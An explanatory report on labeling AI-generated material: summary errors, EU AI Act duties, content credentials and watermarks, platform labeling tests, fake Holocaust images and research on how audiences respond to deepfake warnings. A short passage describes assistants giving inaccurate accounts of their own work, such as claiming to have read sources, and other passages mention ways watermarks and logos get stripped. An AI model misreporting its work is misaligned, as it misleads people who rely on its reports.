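A summary should link to the original documents, preferably to the relevant passages. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), so the summary also has to be fair to readers who never open a link.

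### Three sources and one false quotation

The people, bridge and documents in this example are invented. A local news site asks an AI system to summarize three sources about an old suspension bridge.

- In council minutes from March, Councillor Dena Price says, "The bridge needs repairs before winter."
- In a June report, the engineer Tom Aldous writes, "Two of the six cables are corroded. We do not consider the bridge unsafe at present."
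- In a September newspaper interview, Price says, "If the money isn't there, I would rather close it than gamble."

The system produces this: Councillor Dena Price warned, "Corrosion has made the bridge unsafe, and I would rather close it than gamble before winter."

| Words in the quotation | Origin | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Corrosion has made the bridge unsafe" | Aldous, June | The engineer's subject became Price's claim, and the word "not" disappeared |
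| "I would rather close it than gamble" | Price, September | The condition about money disappeared |
| "before winter" | Price, March | Price had used it of repairs, not of closing the bridge |

An editor who skims the sources for familiar words will find corrosion, "unsafe", "close it" and "winter", and may be satisfied. Searching for part of the quotation could produce an exact match, because Price did say the middle of it. Only a search for the whole quotation would show that it does not appear in the sources.

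The repaired version could read:

> Engineer Tom Aldous reported in June that two of the bridge's six cables were corroded, but he did not consider the bridge unsafe at that time. In March, Councillor Dena Price had asked for repairs before winter. Price told the local newspaper in September, "If the money isn't there, I would rather close it than gamble." The sources suggest that closure depends on funding, but none mentions a decision to close the bridge.

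The label "AI-written summary of three sources" would go underneath, with links to the minutes, the report and the interview. The text is 72 words long, compared with 20 for the false version, and it is less dramatic because Price no longer declares the bridge unsafe. A site with room for one line on a phone could use "Councillor would close bridge if repair money falls short". That line leaves out the engineer, but it is true and is not presented as Price's exact words.

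### The EU's rule on public-interest text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, also requires them to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". That wording covers a news site that puts automatic summaries above its articles and a city council that posts AI summaries of its meetings.

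The rule covers fewer summaries than it might seem to. It excludes a summary that someone privately requests from a browser, because nobody has published the result. The rule is also hard to apply to Apple's notification summaries, which the phone produced for one person, and to an assistant's answer to a single question. However, an answer that millions of people receive in nearly the same words has much the same effect as a published article.

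The duty also has an exception for text that has gone through "a process of human review or editorial control" and for which a person or organization holds "editorial responsibility". Deepfakes have no equivalent exception, so an editor who approves an AI-made picture of a real event, realistic enough to pass for a photograph, still has to disclose that AI made it.

For most text, the reasoning behind the exception is sound. A newspaper already answers for copy from freelancers and news agencies, and readers gain little from knowing which software helped if somebody has checked the facts and will correct mistakes. But summaries are unusually hard to check by reading them, because an altered quotation or a merged event looks normal. An editor can find the error only by going back to the source. At about 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a 1,500-word article takes a little over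 six minutes to read and its ten-sentence summary takes less than one. The Act does not specify which of the two an editor has to read, and since people use summaries to save time, it is tempting to read only the summary.

The *Ars Technica* article shows the gap. It appeared before the rule took effect in August 2026, but it would have had a good claim to the exception because the site had editors, an AI policy and a publisher who took responsibility. That responsibility mattered afterward, when somebody retracted the article and apologized, but it didn't help people who read the quotations in the first two days.

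The exception therefore suits a summary that an editor has compared with its source line by line. It is a poor fit for automatic summaries of a changing news page, because an editor's approval covers only the version they saw. A publisher who relies on the exception should record who compared the text with which sources, and when. The exception removes only the process label, so even after a perfect check, readers need to know that they are reading a summary and where to find the original.

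### An assistant's account of its own work

People sometimes try to verify a summary by asking the assistant how it produced it. The reply is also a reconstruction, because the model generates it afterward in the same way as any other text. In 2025, for example, researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method schools teach of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. But when the researchers traced the calculation inside the model, they found that one pathway had estimated the rough size of the total while another had worked out its last digit.

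An assistant's claim that it copied a quotation exactly or read all three reports is not evidence that it did. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists "Inaccurate claim about source availability" among the errors to watch for. Evidence comes from the tool's log of the pages it opened or from a direct comparison with the source. A newsroom that publishes a note on how it used AI should base the note on the log.

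### The objection that every summary is a paraphrase

One argument against putting a notice on AI summaries is that readers already know a summary is shorter than the document and worded differently. Reporters paraphrase all the time without labeling it. A notice can also do harm, since Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels made people doubt true headlines.

That is right about many everyday uses. Someone who clicks "summarize" on an open article knows that software wrote the result and can look at the original, so a notice adds almost nothing. The tests also don't prove that AI summarizes worse than people do, because none of them scored summaries written by people. Human summaries and quotations probably contain errors too.

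Readers accept a reporter's paraphrase because they assume that the reporter read the source, that the paraphrase is fair to its tone, and that the newspaper will correct mistakes. AI summaries often fail on tone. Xia and colleagues found that browser summaries toned down the anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed any. Edge, for example, turned one article's argument that it was misleading to blame Donald Trump for something into a discussion of whether he was responsible. The researchers see a possible benefit in calmer news, but they point out that a journalist's tone can convey how urgent or important something is. In the EBU study, Perplexity softened the tone inside quotation marks, changing a British union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". The BBC noted that AI assistants, unlike news outlets, have no mechanism for correcting errors.

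How much notice a summary needs depends mostly on where people read it. The heading "Summary" is enough when the article is open beside it. If the summary appears under a publisher's logo, or in a search result that names a single source, readers will assume the words are the publisher's own, so it needs a notice that they are not. A summary of several sources should always identify them, because readers expect a paraphrase to have one source. False quotations are unacceptable in all of these places, because quotation marks present the words as exact.

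## Keeping the disclosure attached when material is copied

A caption on a scene or a source line under a summary helps only people who receive it with the material it describes. Broadcasters could mostly count on that when people watched a program on a channel that controlled all of it. Now anyone can post a 30-second clip within an hour of broadcast to people who have never heard of the program.

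In 2018 a video that looked like surveillance footage spread through WhatsApp in India. It showed two men on a motorbike riding up to children playing cricket in the street, seizing a small boy and speeding away. The scene came from a public education campaign in Pakistan, and in the original the men bring the boy back and hold up a sign about how easily children are kidnapped. The campaign had disclosed the staging clearly, but only in this ending, which somebody had cut from the copy that spread. Over the next eight weeks, mobs hunting for kidnappers killed at least nine innocent people.

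The Archival Producers Alliance advises against relying on opening or closing cards to disclose generated material, because people take excerpts. Some of them are other filmmakers, since documentaries build on earlier ones, as the group's founders told Axios in *The fight to keep documentaries real*. A director who reuses a generated picture as archive material may never have seen the first film's opening card.

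Captions inside the picture last longer, but copying damages them too. A screenshot keeps only what is on screen at that moment and loses the narrator's voice. If a caption appears for five seconds in every twenty, about three screenshots in four will miss it. People also crop widescreen clips to vertical for phones, which keeps only about a third of the picture's width. The crop removes a mark in the corner and both ends of a long caption.

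The visual codes the Alliance suggests have similar weaknesses. Cropping removes a border and hides a change of proportion. A color treatment survives cropping, but people who have seen only the clip won't know what it means.

### How provenance metadata works

Technology companies have tried to keep disclosures attached to copied material by adding *provenance metadata*, or information about a file's origin and later edits, to the file itself. The main standard, known publicly as Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The standard works in five steps.

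1. The camera, editing program or AI generator writes a short record of what it did, including the name of the tool and whether AI made the picture.
2. It runs the picture through a *hash function*, a calculation that turns the contents into a short code. Changing one pixel produces a completely different code.
3. It adds the code to the record and signs the record with a secret key belonging to the company behind the tool.
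4. Anyone with checking software can recalculate the code and test the signature. If somebody has changed the picture, the codes no longer match. If somebody has changed the record, the signature fails.
5. If an editor crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program signs a new record that refers back to the old one.

Fortune (2024) accurately describes the result as tamper-evident. A checker can detect a change, but anyone can delete the credentials, and the file then looks like one that never had them. A screenshot creates a new file with none of the old metadata. A program that recompresses the picture and doesn't support the standard usually drops the metadata too, even if nobody intended to remove it.

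Even intact credentials only describe how material was produced. For example, PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) reported that YouTube had introduced a "Captured with a camera" notice for footage from supported equipment, but a filmed reenactment would also qualify for it.

### Watermarks and visible marks

The generator can put an *invisible watermark* in the picture itself by making tiny changes to brightness and color across the whole image, which a matching detector looks for. Developers usually train the generator and detector on compressed, resized and cropped copies so that the detector still works on damaged pictures. The watermark has no room for a caption, and often records only that a particular company's system made the image. But it can hold a reference number that leads to the full credentials in an online database,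 which partly makes up for lost metadata.

People can still remove a watermark, for example by running the picture through another image generator that redraws it with new pixels but almost the same content. They can also try to copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to discredit the photograph.

Text watermarks work through word choice. In one well-known method, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half, differently at each step, and slightly favors one half when it picks the next token. Ordinary text uses the favored half about 50% of the time. If watermarked text uses it 65% of the time, a 200-token passage has 130 favored tokens instead of the expected 100, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 passages. A 20-token sentence has 13 instead of 10, which happens by chance about 13% of the time. The detector is therefore useful for a long summary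 but nearly useless for one sentence copied from it. Paraphrasing or translating replaces the words and can remove the mark.

Visible marks are the easiest to understand but also the easiest to remove. OpenAI put a logo on clips from Sora, its video app, and services that strip it soon appeared online, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Customers on the "pro" plan could download some clips without the logo, and the version for software developers added neither the logo nor credentials.

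| Mark | Compressing again | Cropping | Screenshot | Deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption or logo in the picture | Survives | Lost if near the edge | Survives if on screen at the time | Easy |
| Content Credentials | Usually lost, unless the software supports them | Usually lost, unless the software supports them | Lost | Very easy |
| Invisible watermark in a picture | Usually survives | Usually survives, unless little of the picture is left | Often survives | Harder, but possible |

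Companies can also store a *fingerprint* of each item their system produces, a compact description that they can later compare with suspect files. The fingerprint is kept outside the file, so people who copy the file can't remove it, but only a company that stored the fingerprint can make the comparison.

### Tests of platform labeling

The public sees this hidden information only if a platform reads it and displays a notice. In October 2025 The Washington Post made one video with Sora, confirmed that its credentials included the words "Created using Generative AI", and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube displayed a notice, which viewers had to open the description to see. It read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

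One clip can't give a reliable rate. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test the same month on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It repeated the test in spring 2026 with images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and reported the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

| Test | Material posted | Labeled as AI |
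|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8, as "altered or synthetic" |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 posts (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55% |
| Indicator, spring 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, on the same 5 platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images (14%) |

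Every platform except Instagram improved between Indicator's two rounds. Some failures began before the upload. Meta, for example, did not seem to be adding credentials to material from its own meta.ai site, although it sits on the coalition's steering committee. Other failures came after the upload because, as Adobe's Andy Parsons told Indicator, platforms sometimes read the credentials for internal purposes and don't show them to users.

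These rates are probably higher than they would be for copied documentary clips. The testers uploaded files from companies that had promised to mark their output. A clip from a film has already gone through an editing program and a streaming service, and perhaps a screen recorder, any of which may remove the marks. People who make deceptive pictures can also choose tools that add no marks. When only some items are labeled, viewers who get used to labels may take unlabeled items for genuine.

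In May 2026, YouTube began detecting AI use and adding labels when uploaders had not, according to The Washington Times (2026). The new labels appear above the description on long videos and over the picture on short ones, as EMARKETER's *YouTube's automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust* reported, so viewers no longer have to open a menu to see them.

According to YouTube's help page, credentials trigger a disclosure when they indicate that AI made the *entire* video. The credentials in a 52-minute documentary with six AI scenes would not meet that condition. Its makers should declare the use of AI when they upload the film, and they still need captions to show viewers which scenes are AI-generated.

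### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format" and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. This duty to add hidden marks is separate from deployers' duty to show people a label.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, gave providers until December 2 of that year to mark the output of systems already on the market before August 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Newer systems had to comply from August 2. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) points out that the extra time has now run out. Providers don't have to mark material generated before August 2, according to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines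 published*, although Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Commission recommends it where feasible. Many unmarked AI pictures will therefore stay in circulation.

Section 1 of the European Commission's Code of Practice sets out how providers can comply. Signatories must normally use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for pictures, sound and video, because no single technique is reliable enough. Plain text can't hold metadata, so a watermark is enough, and very short text needs no mark. The marks must survive ordinary processing such as recompression, cropping and screenshots, as well as a recording being played aloud and recorded again. Providers must also test how well the marks resist deliberate removal.

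Signatories also may not intentionally strip metadata from files users put into their systems, and they must forbid customers to remove it. They must offer free tools for checking their marks, though they may restrict text detectors to verified experts. In October 2025, by contrast, the detectors for Sora's and Google's watermarks were not public. By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together to a minimum standard, so that a fact-checker doesn't have to try one company's tool after another.

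About 190 organizations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. In August, Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its Claude models (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). However, the Code requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, and companies may rely on their own tests until recognized benchmarks exist.

The Code is weakest on platforms, which are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata. Slaughter and May (2026) asks who is liable if someone strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it widely. The Code doesn't settle whether it would be the provider whose marks failed or the platform that carried the clip. The invisible watermark may survive in such a clip, but someone has to check for it.

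Some other laws require more of platforms. A California law signed in October 2025 requires large platforms to make "conspicuously available" any information in a file that could show AI generated or altered it, according to The Washington Post. China's labeling rules, which took effect in September 2025, require platforms to check uploads for metadata and to label items as "suspected" AI when they find only technical traces of AI generation. The "suspected" label suits clips that have lost their marks, but platforms will also apply it to some genuine pictures.

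### The Auschwitz Memorial and pictures that never had a notice

All these methods preserve a notice or mark that somebody attached, but many AI pictures of the past never had one. In January 2025 the Australian news agency AAP rated a picture of prisoners after the liberation of Auschwitz as false. Williams (2025), in *History being rewritten with AI images of The Beatles, Auschwitz liberation*, explained that AI had generated it.

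The Auschwitz Memorial, the museum at the former camp, has long posted victims' photographs and short biographies on social media. In June 2025 it objected to a Facebook page, "90's History", that was copying names, dates and other facts from those posts and adding generated pictures, according to PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025). The page replaced the grainy archive photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman, with a polished portrait. It also invented a birthday scene with a cake for Léon Gorfinkel, a French Jewish child murdered at Auschwitz, according to Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media*.

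The genuine details in such posts make the fabricated parts harder to spot. A reader who looks up Waterman-de Jong will find that she existed and died at Auschwitz, and may conclude that the portrait is genuine too. Adding an "AI-generated" label would help, but the portrait would still take the place of an existing photograph.

Money seems to be the main motive for posting fake Holocaust photographs. Amateur Photographer's *Historians alarmed by fake AI Holocaust photos on Facebook* reports that a creator in Pakistan told the BBC a page with 300,000 followers could earn $1,000 a month if its content attracted audiences in richer countries. AAP's *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* found that many fake photographs from similar pages had no AI label, though some did, and that most of the accounts were run from Pakistan. European regulators can do little about an anonymous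 page abroad, even if its owner counts as a deployer.

Historians have worked for years to establish who made the few genuine photographs and films of the Holocaust, and when. The Jerusalem Post mentions their study of the Auschwitz Album, a set of photographs from the camp. Social media users who see a generated scene in passing don't check where it came from. In an open letter of January 13, 2026, memorial sites and other institutions wrote that users increasingly doubt even authentic documents, according to the Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site (2026). If so, fakes harm archives both by misleading some people and by making others doubt the originals.

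The memorials have asked platforms to let users report such pictures as misinformation, always label them, delete those that break the labeling rule, and stop paying the accounts that post them. Stopping the payments is the most promising measure because it removes the reason for making the pictures and works even if no mark survives copying. The EU's marking duty could help with the labels, since a provider's watermark goes into the picture whether or not the page's owner wants it.

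### What makers, platforms and archives should do

A caption that stays on screen throughout a reconstruction is the notice most likely to survive copying, provided it fits inside the middle third of the frame. Makers should also release their own captioned clips, because people sharing a scene will often take the easiest copy to find. Editing programs may drop the credentials from generated shots, so someone should check that the finished file still has them. The file's caption field is a good place for a label such as "AI reconstruction based on the harbor log", since an AI tool will normally record only that AI made the picture.

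Only platforms can keep metadata from being lost at upload and show it next to the picture. They should also add their labels to the copies that users download, because a notice that appears only on the platform's page doesn't travel with the file. Upload forms that ask only about AI miss filmed reenactments. Adding a question about whether the video shows an event as it happened would cover both AI reconstructions and reenactments.

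Archives have to keep new reconstructions from entering their collections as records. The Trust in Archives Initiative (2026), a collaboration of archivists, archival producers and technologists, has released tools to help archives deal with AI, including questions of authenticity and provenance. An archive that accepts a documentary should ask for its cue sheet, because in thirty years nobody may be able to pick out the AI shots by eye. For doubtful items, it can use the detectors that the Code requires. Signatories must supply the result on request as a signed, dated file, which the archive can store with the picture. A negative result means only that this detector found no mark.

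Archives can also publish their originals with a date, a source and a catalog number, so that people can compare other images with them. The Auschwitz Memorial could flatly reject the fake of July 2026 because it knows the surviving photographs well, whereas an archive with a million uncataloged pictures can't reject a fake so firmly.

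## Testing whether audiences understand the disclosure

A caption that survives copying and cropping can still fail, because viewers may overlook, misread or forget it. Producers can check that a notice is accurate and legible, but they can only find out whether it works by testing it with an audience. Researchers have measured four separate outcomes.

Suppose a scene in the invented film about the 1962 robbery trial shows a robber holding a gun, as the witness Ruth Kerr described. The caption reads "AI reconstruction of Ruth Kerr's testimony".

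| Outcome | What it means for this scene | A question that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The viewer saw the caption | "Did any words appear on the picture? What were they?" |
| Understanding | The viewer knows that nobody filmed the robbery and that the scene follows one witness | "Did a camera film any of this during the robbery?" |
| Believing | The viewer trusts the scene about as much as Kerr's word deserves | "How sure are you that the robber had a gun?" |
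| Remembering | A week later, the viewer still knows that the gun comes from Kerr's testimony | "How do you know that the robber had a gun?" |

Viewers can read a caption and still misunderstand it, for example by taking "reconstruction" to mean restored footage. They can also understand it at the time but, a week later, remember the reconstructed gun as something they saw in real footage.

Most researchers in this area study misinformation, so they usually measure belief and count a fall in belief as a success. That makes sense when the material is fake, but if Kerr was right about the gun, a notice that makes viewers doubt it does some harm. The main purpose of a disclosure is to help viewers understand, and researchers have measured understanding less often.

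### Staged news and historical films

In a 1992 experiment on labels for staged video in television news, viewers found a labeled story about as credible as the same story without labels. When the newscast contained a second labeled story, though, they rated the labeled version significantly less credible than the unlabeled one, perhaps because they began to think that the program habitually staged things. The labels did not significantly affect the credibility of other, unlabeled stories in the newscast. The experiment measured credibility, so it does not show whether viewers could tell re-creations from footage, which was the question that troubled NBC in 1989.

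In *Social utility theory*, Wood, Nelson and colleagues came closer to measuring understanding. They studied video news releases, which are publicity films that organizations supply to newsrooms as finished news items. Viewers were most likely to recognize where such an item came from if they had read about video news releases beforehand and then saw a labeled one. This supports using both an opening card that explains the caption and the caption itself.

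*Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (Butler, Zaromb and colleagues, 2009) is the most useful of the older experiments, and it tested memory. Students read short, accurate texts about historical events and watched clips from feature films on the same subjects. Each clip lasted about five minutes and contained one fact that agreed with the text and one that contradicted it (Jarrett, 2009, *Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history*). In *The Last Samurai*, for example, American soldiers train the Japanese army, but the Japanese actually hired French advisers. Before each clip, the students received no warning, a general warning that popular films can be inaccurate, or a specific warning about the error. They took a test on the texts a week later.

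When film and text agreed, students who had seen the clip recalled the fact about 50% better than those who had only read the text. When the two disagreed, students gave the film's version up to half the time, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Historical movies help students learn*. The general warning did not prevent this, but the specific warning did. The university says it did so "completely", while the researchers' own summary says "substantially", which is the safer description. In a follow-up with 54 students, many were confident of their wrong answers, and some remembered reading the false detail in the text.

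These students knew they were watching Hollywood films with actors, not records of events, and they still learned invented details as history. Even a perfectly understood label can therefore leave viewers with false memories, which is a reason to remove unsupported details from a reconstruction as well as label it. It is also a reason to prefer notices that identify what the makers invented, such as "Faces are imagined", over the bare word "reconstruction". Such a notice is weaker than the specific warnings in the experiment, because it doesn't give viewers the right answer to remember instead.

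Asking viewers to watch for errors is no substitute for a specific warning. In *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning: Mnemonic effects of monitoring misinformation* (Umanath, Butler and Marsh, 2012), participants told to look out for inaccuracies in the films absorbed just as much misinformation as those who weren't. Even a specific warning may wear off. The tests covered only a week, and Butler told Live Science, in *Students Recall More Hollywood than History*, that people might eventually forget the warning but remember the wrong information.

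### Viewers who know that a video is fake

In the *continued influence effect*, people keep relying on information after learning that it is false. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, found the effect even in people who remembered a retraction well. Explaining the effect to participants in detail beforehand reduced it but did not remove it, and a general reminder that facts often go unchecked helped less.

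Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether the same happens with AI video. They invented a local official, John Carter, and filmed an actor as Carter admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. They then made a deepfake of the scene by swapping in another actor's face. In a control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

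In their first experiment, 75 Americans watched the deepfake after being warned it was one, and 100 watched the control version. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with zero meaning "impossible to say". The warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40, a gap of 0.96 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical member of the warned group would think Carter guiltier than about 83% of the control group did.

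Fifty-two of the 75 warned participants agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it.

The second experiment, with 275 people, also included the real video and compared the specific warning with a general warning that deepfakes exist. The table gives the average ratings on the same scale.

| Warning before the video | Guilt, after the deepfake | Guilt, after the real video | "Is it a deepfake?", deepfake | "Is it a deepfake?", real video |
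|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 | 1.88 | 0.97 |

The control group, who could not hear the confession, gave an average guilt rating of −0.29. Compared with this group, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 with the specific warning, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the effect.

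The general warning lowered guilt ratings for the deepfake almost as much, but it did not make people any more likely to think the video was fake. It also made them doubt a genuine confession. Because the warning reduced belief without improving understanding, Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings altogether. A broadcaster that opens a documentary with "This program may contain AI-generated scenes" gives this kind of warning, and viewers may then doubt the archive footage.

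People also tended to believe the specific warning when it wrongly labeled the real video a deepfake. Producers who mistakenly caption real footage as AI can therefore expect some viewers to dismiss the footage.

In a third experiment, 223 British participants watched another fictional character, a vegan influencer, confess to eating meat. Of those who saw an AI-generated version without a warning, 87.5% believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56% of those who received the specific warning.

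The most serious doubt about these results is that Carter is fictional, so some participants may have treated the deepfaked confession as part of a plot. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it. The effect might be smaller with a real person about whom viewers know other things. However, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which manipulated clips reduced support for politicians among viewers who suspected the footage, and fact-checks did not fully restore that support.

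*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), the newest follow-up, was much larger, with two experiments of 1,250 British participants each. Everyone read about an invented hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness accusing a local politician. A warning that the video was a deepfake and probably false stayed on screen for at least five seconds beforehand. In the first experiment, the warning affected opinions of the video more than opinions of the politician. It explained about 27% of the variation in how fake people thought the video was, but only about 13% of the variation in how guilty they thought the politician was.

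Spearing and colleagues then added a voiceover describing the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the voiceover only halved the deepfake's effect. One explanation they offer is that a warning leaves a gap in the story. Participants who discounted the witness had no other suspect, so some went back to the original one. If that is right, a documentary maker should fill the gap with what the evidence supports, using a disclosure such as "AI reconstruction. Police never identified the driver."

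*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) showed some of its 443 participants homemade deepfakes about invented political scandals and gave others the same stories as text or synthetic audio. The deepfakes planted false memories, but not consistently more than plain text did, so pictures may not be the main problem. In a follow-up with 300 people, the fakes had no measurable lasting effect on beliefs or memories after participants received a full explanation. This is more encouraging than the results for warnings, but viewers at home rarely get such an explanation.

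### How much attention labels attract

The researchers showed the warning by itself on the screen before the video, so all these participants had to see it. Ordinary labels share a page with other content, and readers may miss them. *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022) reports two online experiments in which readers paid little attention to labels identifying the type of news story. When a label came with an explanation, readers recalled it more easily and were better at choosing the right label for the story.

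People look at labels when there is little else to see. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at faces. Some faces were labeled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", and others had no label. Labels drew attention within about a third of a second. Participants looked at labeled faces in more, shorter glances but for no longer overall, dividing the same time between the face and the words. Film viewers would have to take time from a moving scene to read a caption, and the scene usually carries the story.

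Viewers who notice a label tend to accept it, even when it is wrong. In *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images changed people's beliefs about how the images were made, whether or not AI had made them.

### Process labels, warnings and their limits

The process label "AI-generated" makes people believe material a little less, but it often has no further effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which makes its results easier to generalize than those from volunteer panels. Participants read an article about a universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

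The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and readers' interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on general worry about misinformation. The drop in perceived accuracy was 0.16 points smaller among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, which implies a drop of about 0.08 points for them and 0.24 for the others. Part of the drop therefore seems to come from unfamiliarity with generative AI, and it may have shrunk since the survey in mid-2024.

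In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,601 Americans using messages that argued for or against public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*. Most participants believed the labels, but here too the labels didn't make the messages less persuasive. That is reasonable, since an argument can be good whoever makes it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a picture, which persuades people that something happened by seeming to record it.

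Wittenberg and colleagues made the most direct comparison between process labels and warnings about misleading content. After seeing a misleading post, participants reported how likely they were to share or respond to it, did an unrelated task, and then rated their belief in its claims.

In the October 2023 experiment, with 3,223 people, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a "manipulated" label by 0.27 and a "false" label by 0.23. The difference between "AI-generated" and "manipulated" was statistically significant, but the difference between "AI-generated" and "false" was not. The December experiment, with 4,356 people, also tested combined labels. Labeling an image "Generated using AI" and warning that it could mislead lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, more than either did alone.

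Together, however, the two notices lowered the credibility of the image by 0.38 standard deviations, less than the sum of their separate effects, which is about 0.57. Participants who had already learned that the image was artificial were less affected by hearing that it might mislead, presumably because they had drawn that conclusion themselves. When the label mentioned only AI, people were about as willing to share the post as before.

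These experiments support putting a warning on a misleading image, but a producer can't use the stronger wording for an honest reconstruction, because calling it "misleading" would be false. The label has to make viewers less likely to believe that a camera was present without making them less likely to believe that the event took place. None of these experiments tested a label designed to do both.

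### True items that lose belief and false ones that gain it

Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels made people less willing to believe or share even true headlines, because their 4,976 American and British participants took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had done all the work, rather than that the headline was false. A notice can correct the assumption that no human was involved by describing what people contributed, for example "Script by our reporters from court records. Pictures made with AI".

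Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled material. When fact-checkers' warnings appear on only some false stories, readers may trust the stories without warnings more because they assume someone has checked them. Psychologists call this the *implied truth effect*. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, looked for a similar effect with AI labels. They showed 1,354 people news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images.

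Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated images, as intended. But they also made participants more likely to believe false claims with unlabeled human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with labeled AI images. Participants used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim, although it described only the picture. In earlier group discussions, 18 people from Europe and the United States considered labels helpful for spotting AI images and avoiding deception, so users' approval doesn't show that labels have no side effects.

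*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* raises the same two concerns, about true information and about labeling only some items, since nobody can label every AI image. Indicator found that platforms labeled only a third or two thirds of test material, so the unlabeled items may seem more credible than they should.

Some experiments have found no side effects on other material. The labels on staged news in 1992 did not change the credibility of unlabeled stories in the same newscast, and the label in Wang and colleagues' survey did not make people more worried about misinformation in general. Spearing and colleagues note that warnings have sometimes raised trust in other content and sometimes lowered it. They could not resolve this because each participant saw only one deepfake. It seems safest to treat the implied truth effect as a real risk where people sort through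 many items quickly, such as a social media feed, and as an unproven risk inside a documentary.

If five of six AI sequences in a documentary have captions and an editor forgets the sixth, viewers who have learned the pattern have good reason to take it for archive footage. The production's cue sheet should make it easy to check that every item has its caption. Mitrevska and colleagues also make a case for labeling human-made material alongside AI material. In a film, this would mean putting captions such as "Police photograph, 1962" on the records, so that viewers never have to infer anything from a missing caption.

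### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the material tested. A fall in belief was an improvement for the misleading images in Wittenberg and colleagues' study but a problem for the true headlines in Altay and Gilardi's. People also have firmer views on some subjects than others. Most British adults already had political attitudes that bore on a basic income, but viewers had no reason to think John Carter honest or dishonest before they saw him on video. Labels and fakes both have less effect when viewers bring their own knowledge.

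Even small features of the material, such as a speaker's accent, can affect whether audiences think it is real. Spearing and colleagues gave their synthetic witness either an Indian or a British accent, and British participants found the Indian-accented version more reliable and less likely to be fake. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that people notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily when they know the accent well. Producers testing whether a cloned voice will fool its audience should therefore include both listeners who share the speaker's accent and listeners who don't.

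The effect of a label can even reverse with the subject matter. The Debrief describes an experiment in the *Journal of Science Communication* in which more than 400 people judged science posts on social media. An AI label made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less so. The sample was only about a twelfth the size of Altay and Gilardi's, so this result deserves less weight, but it suggests that a label tested on one kind of material may have a different effect on another.

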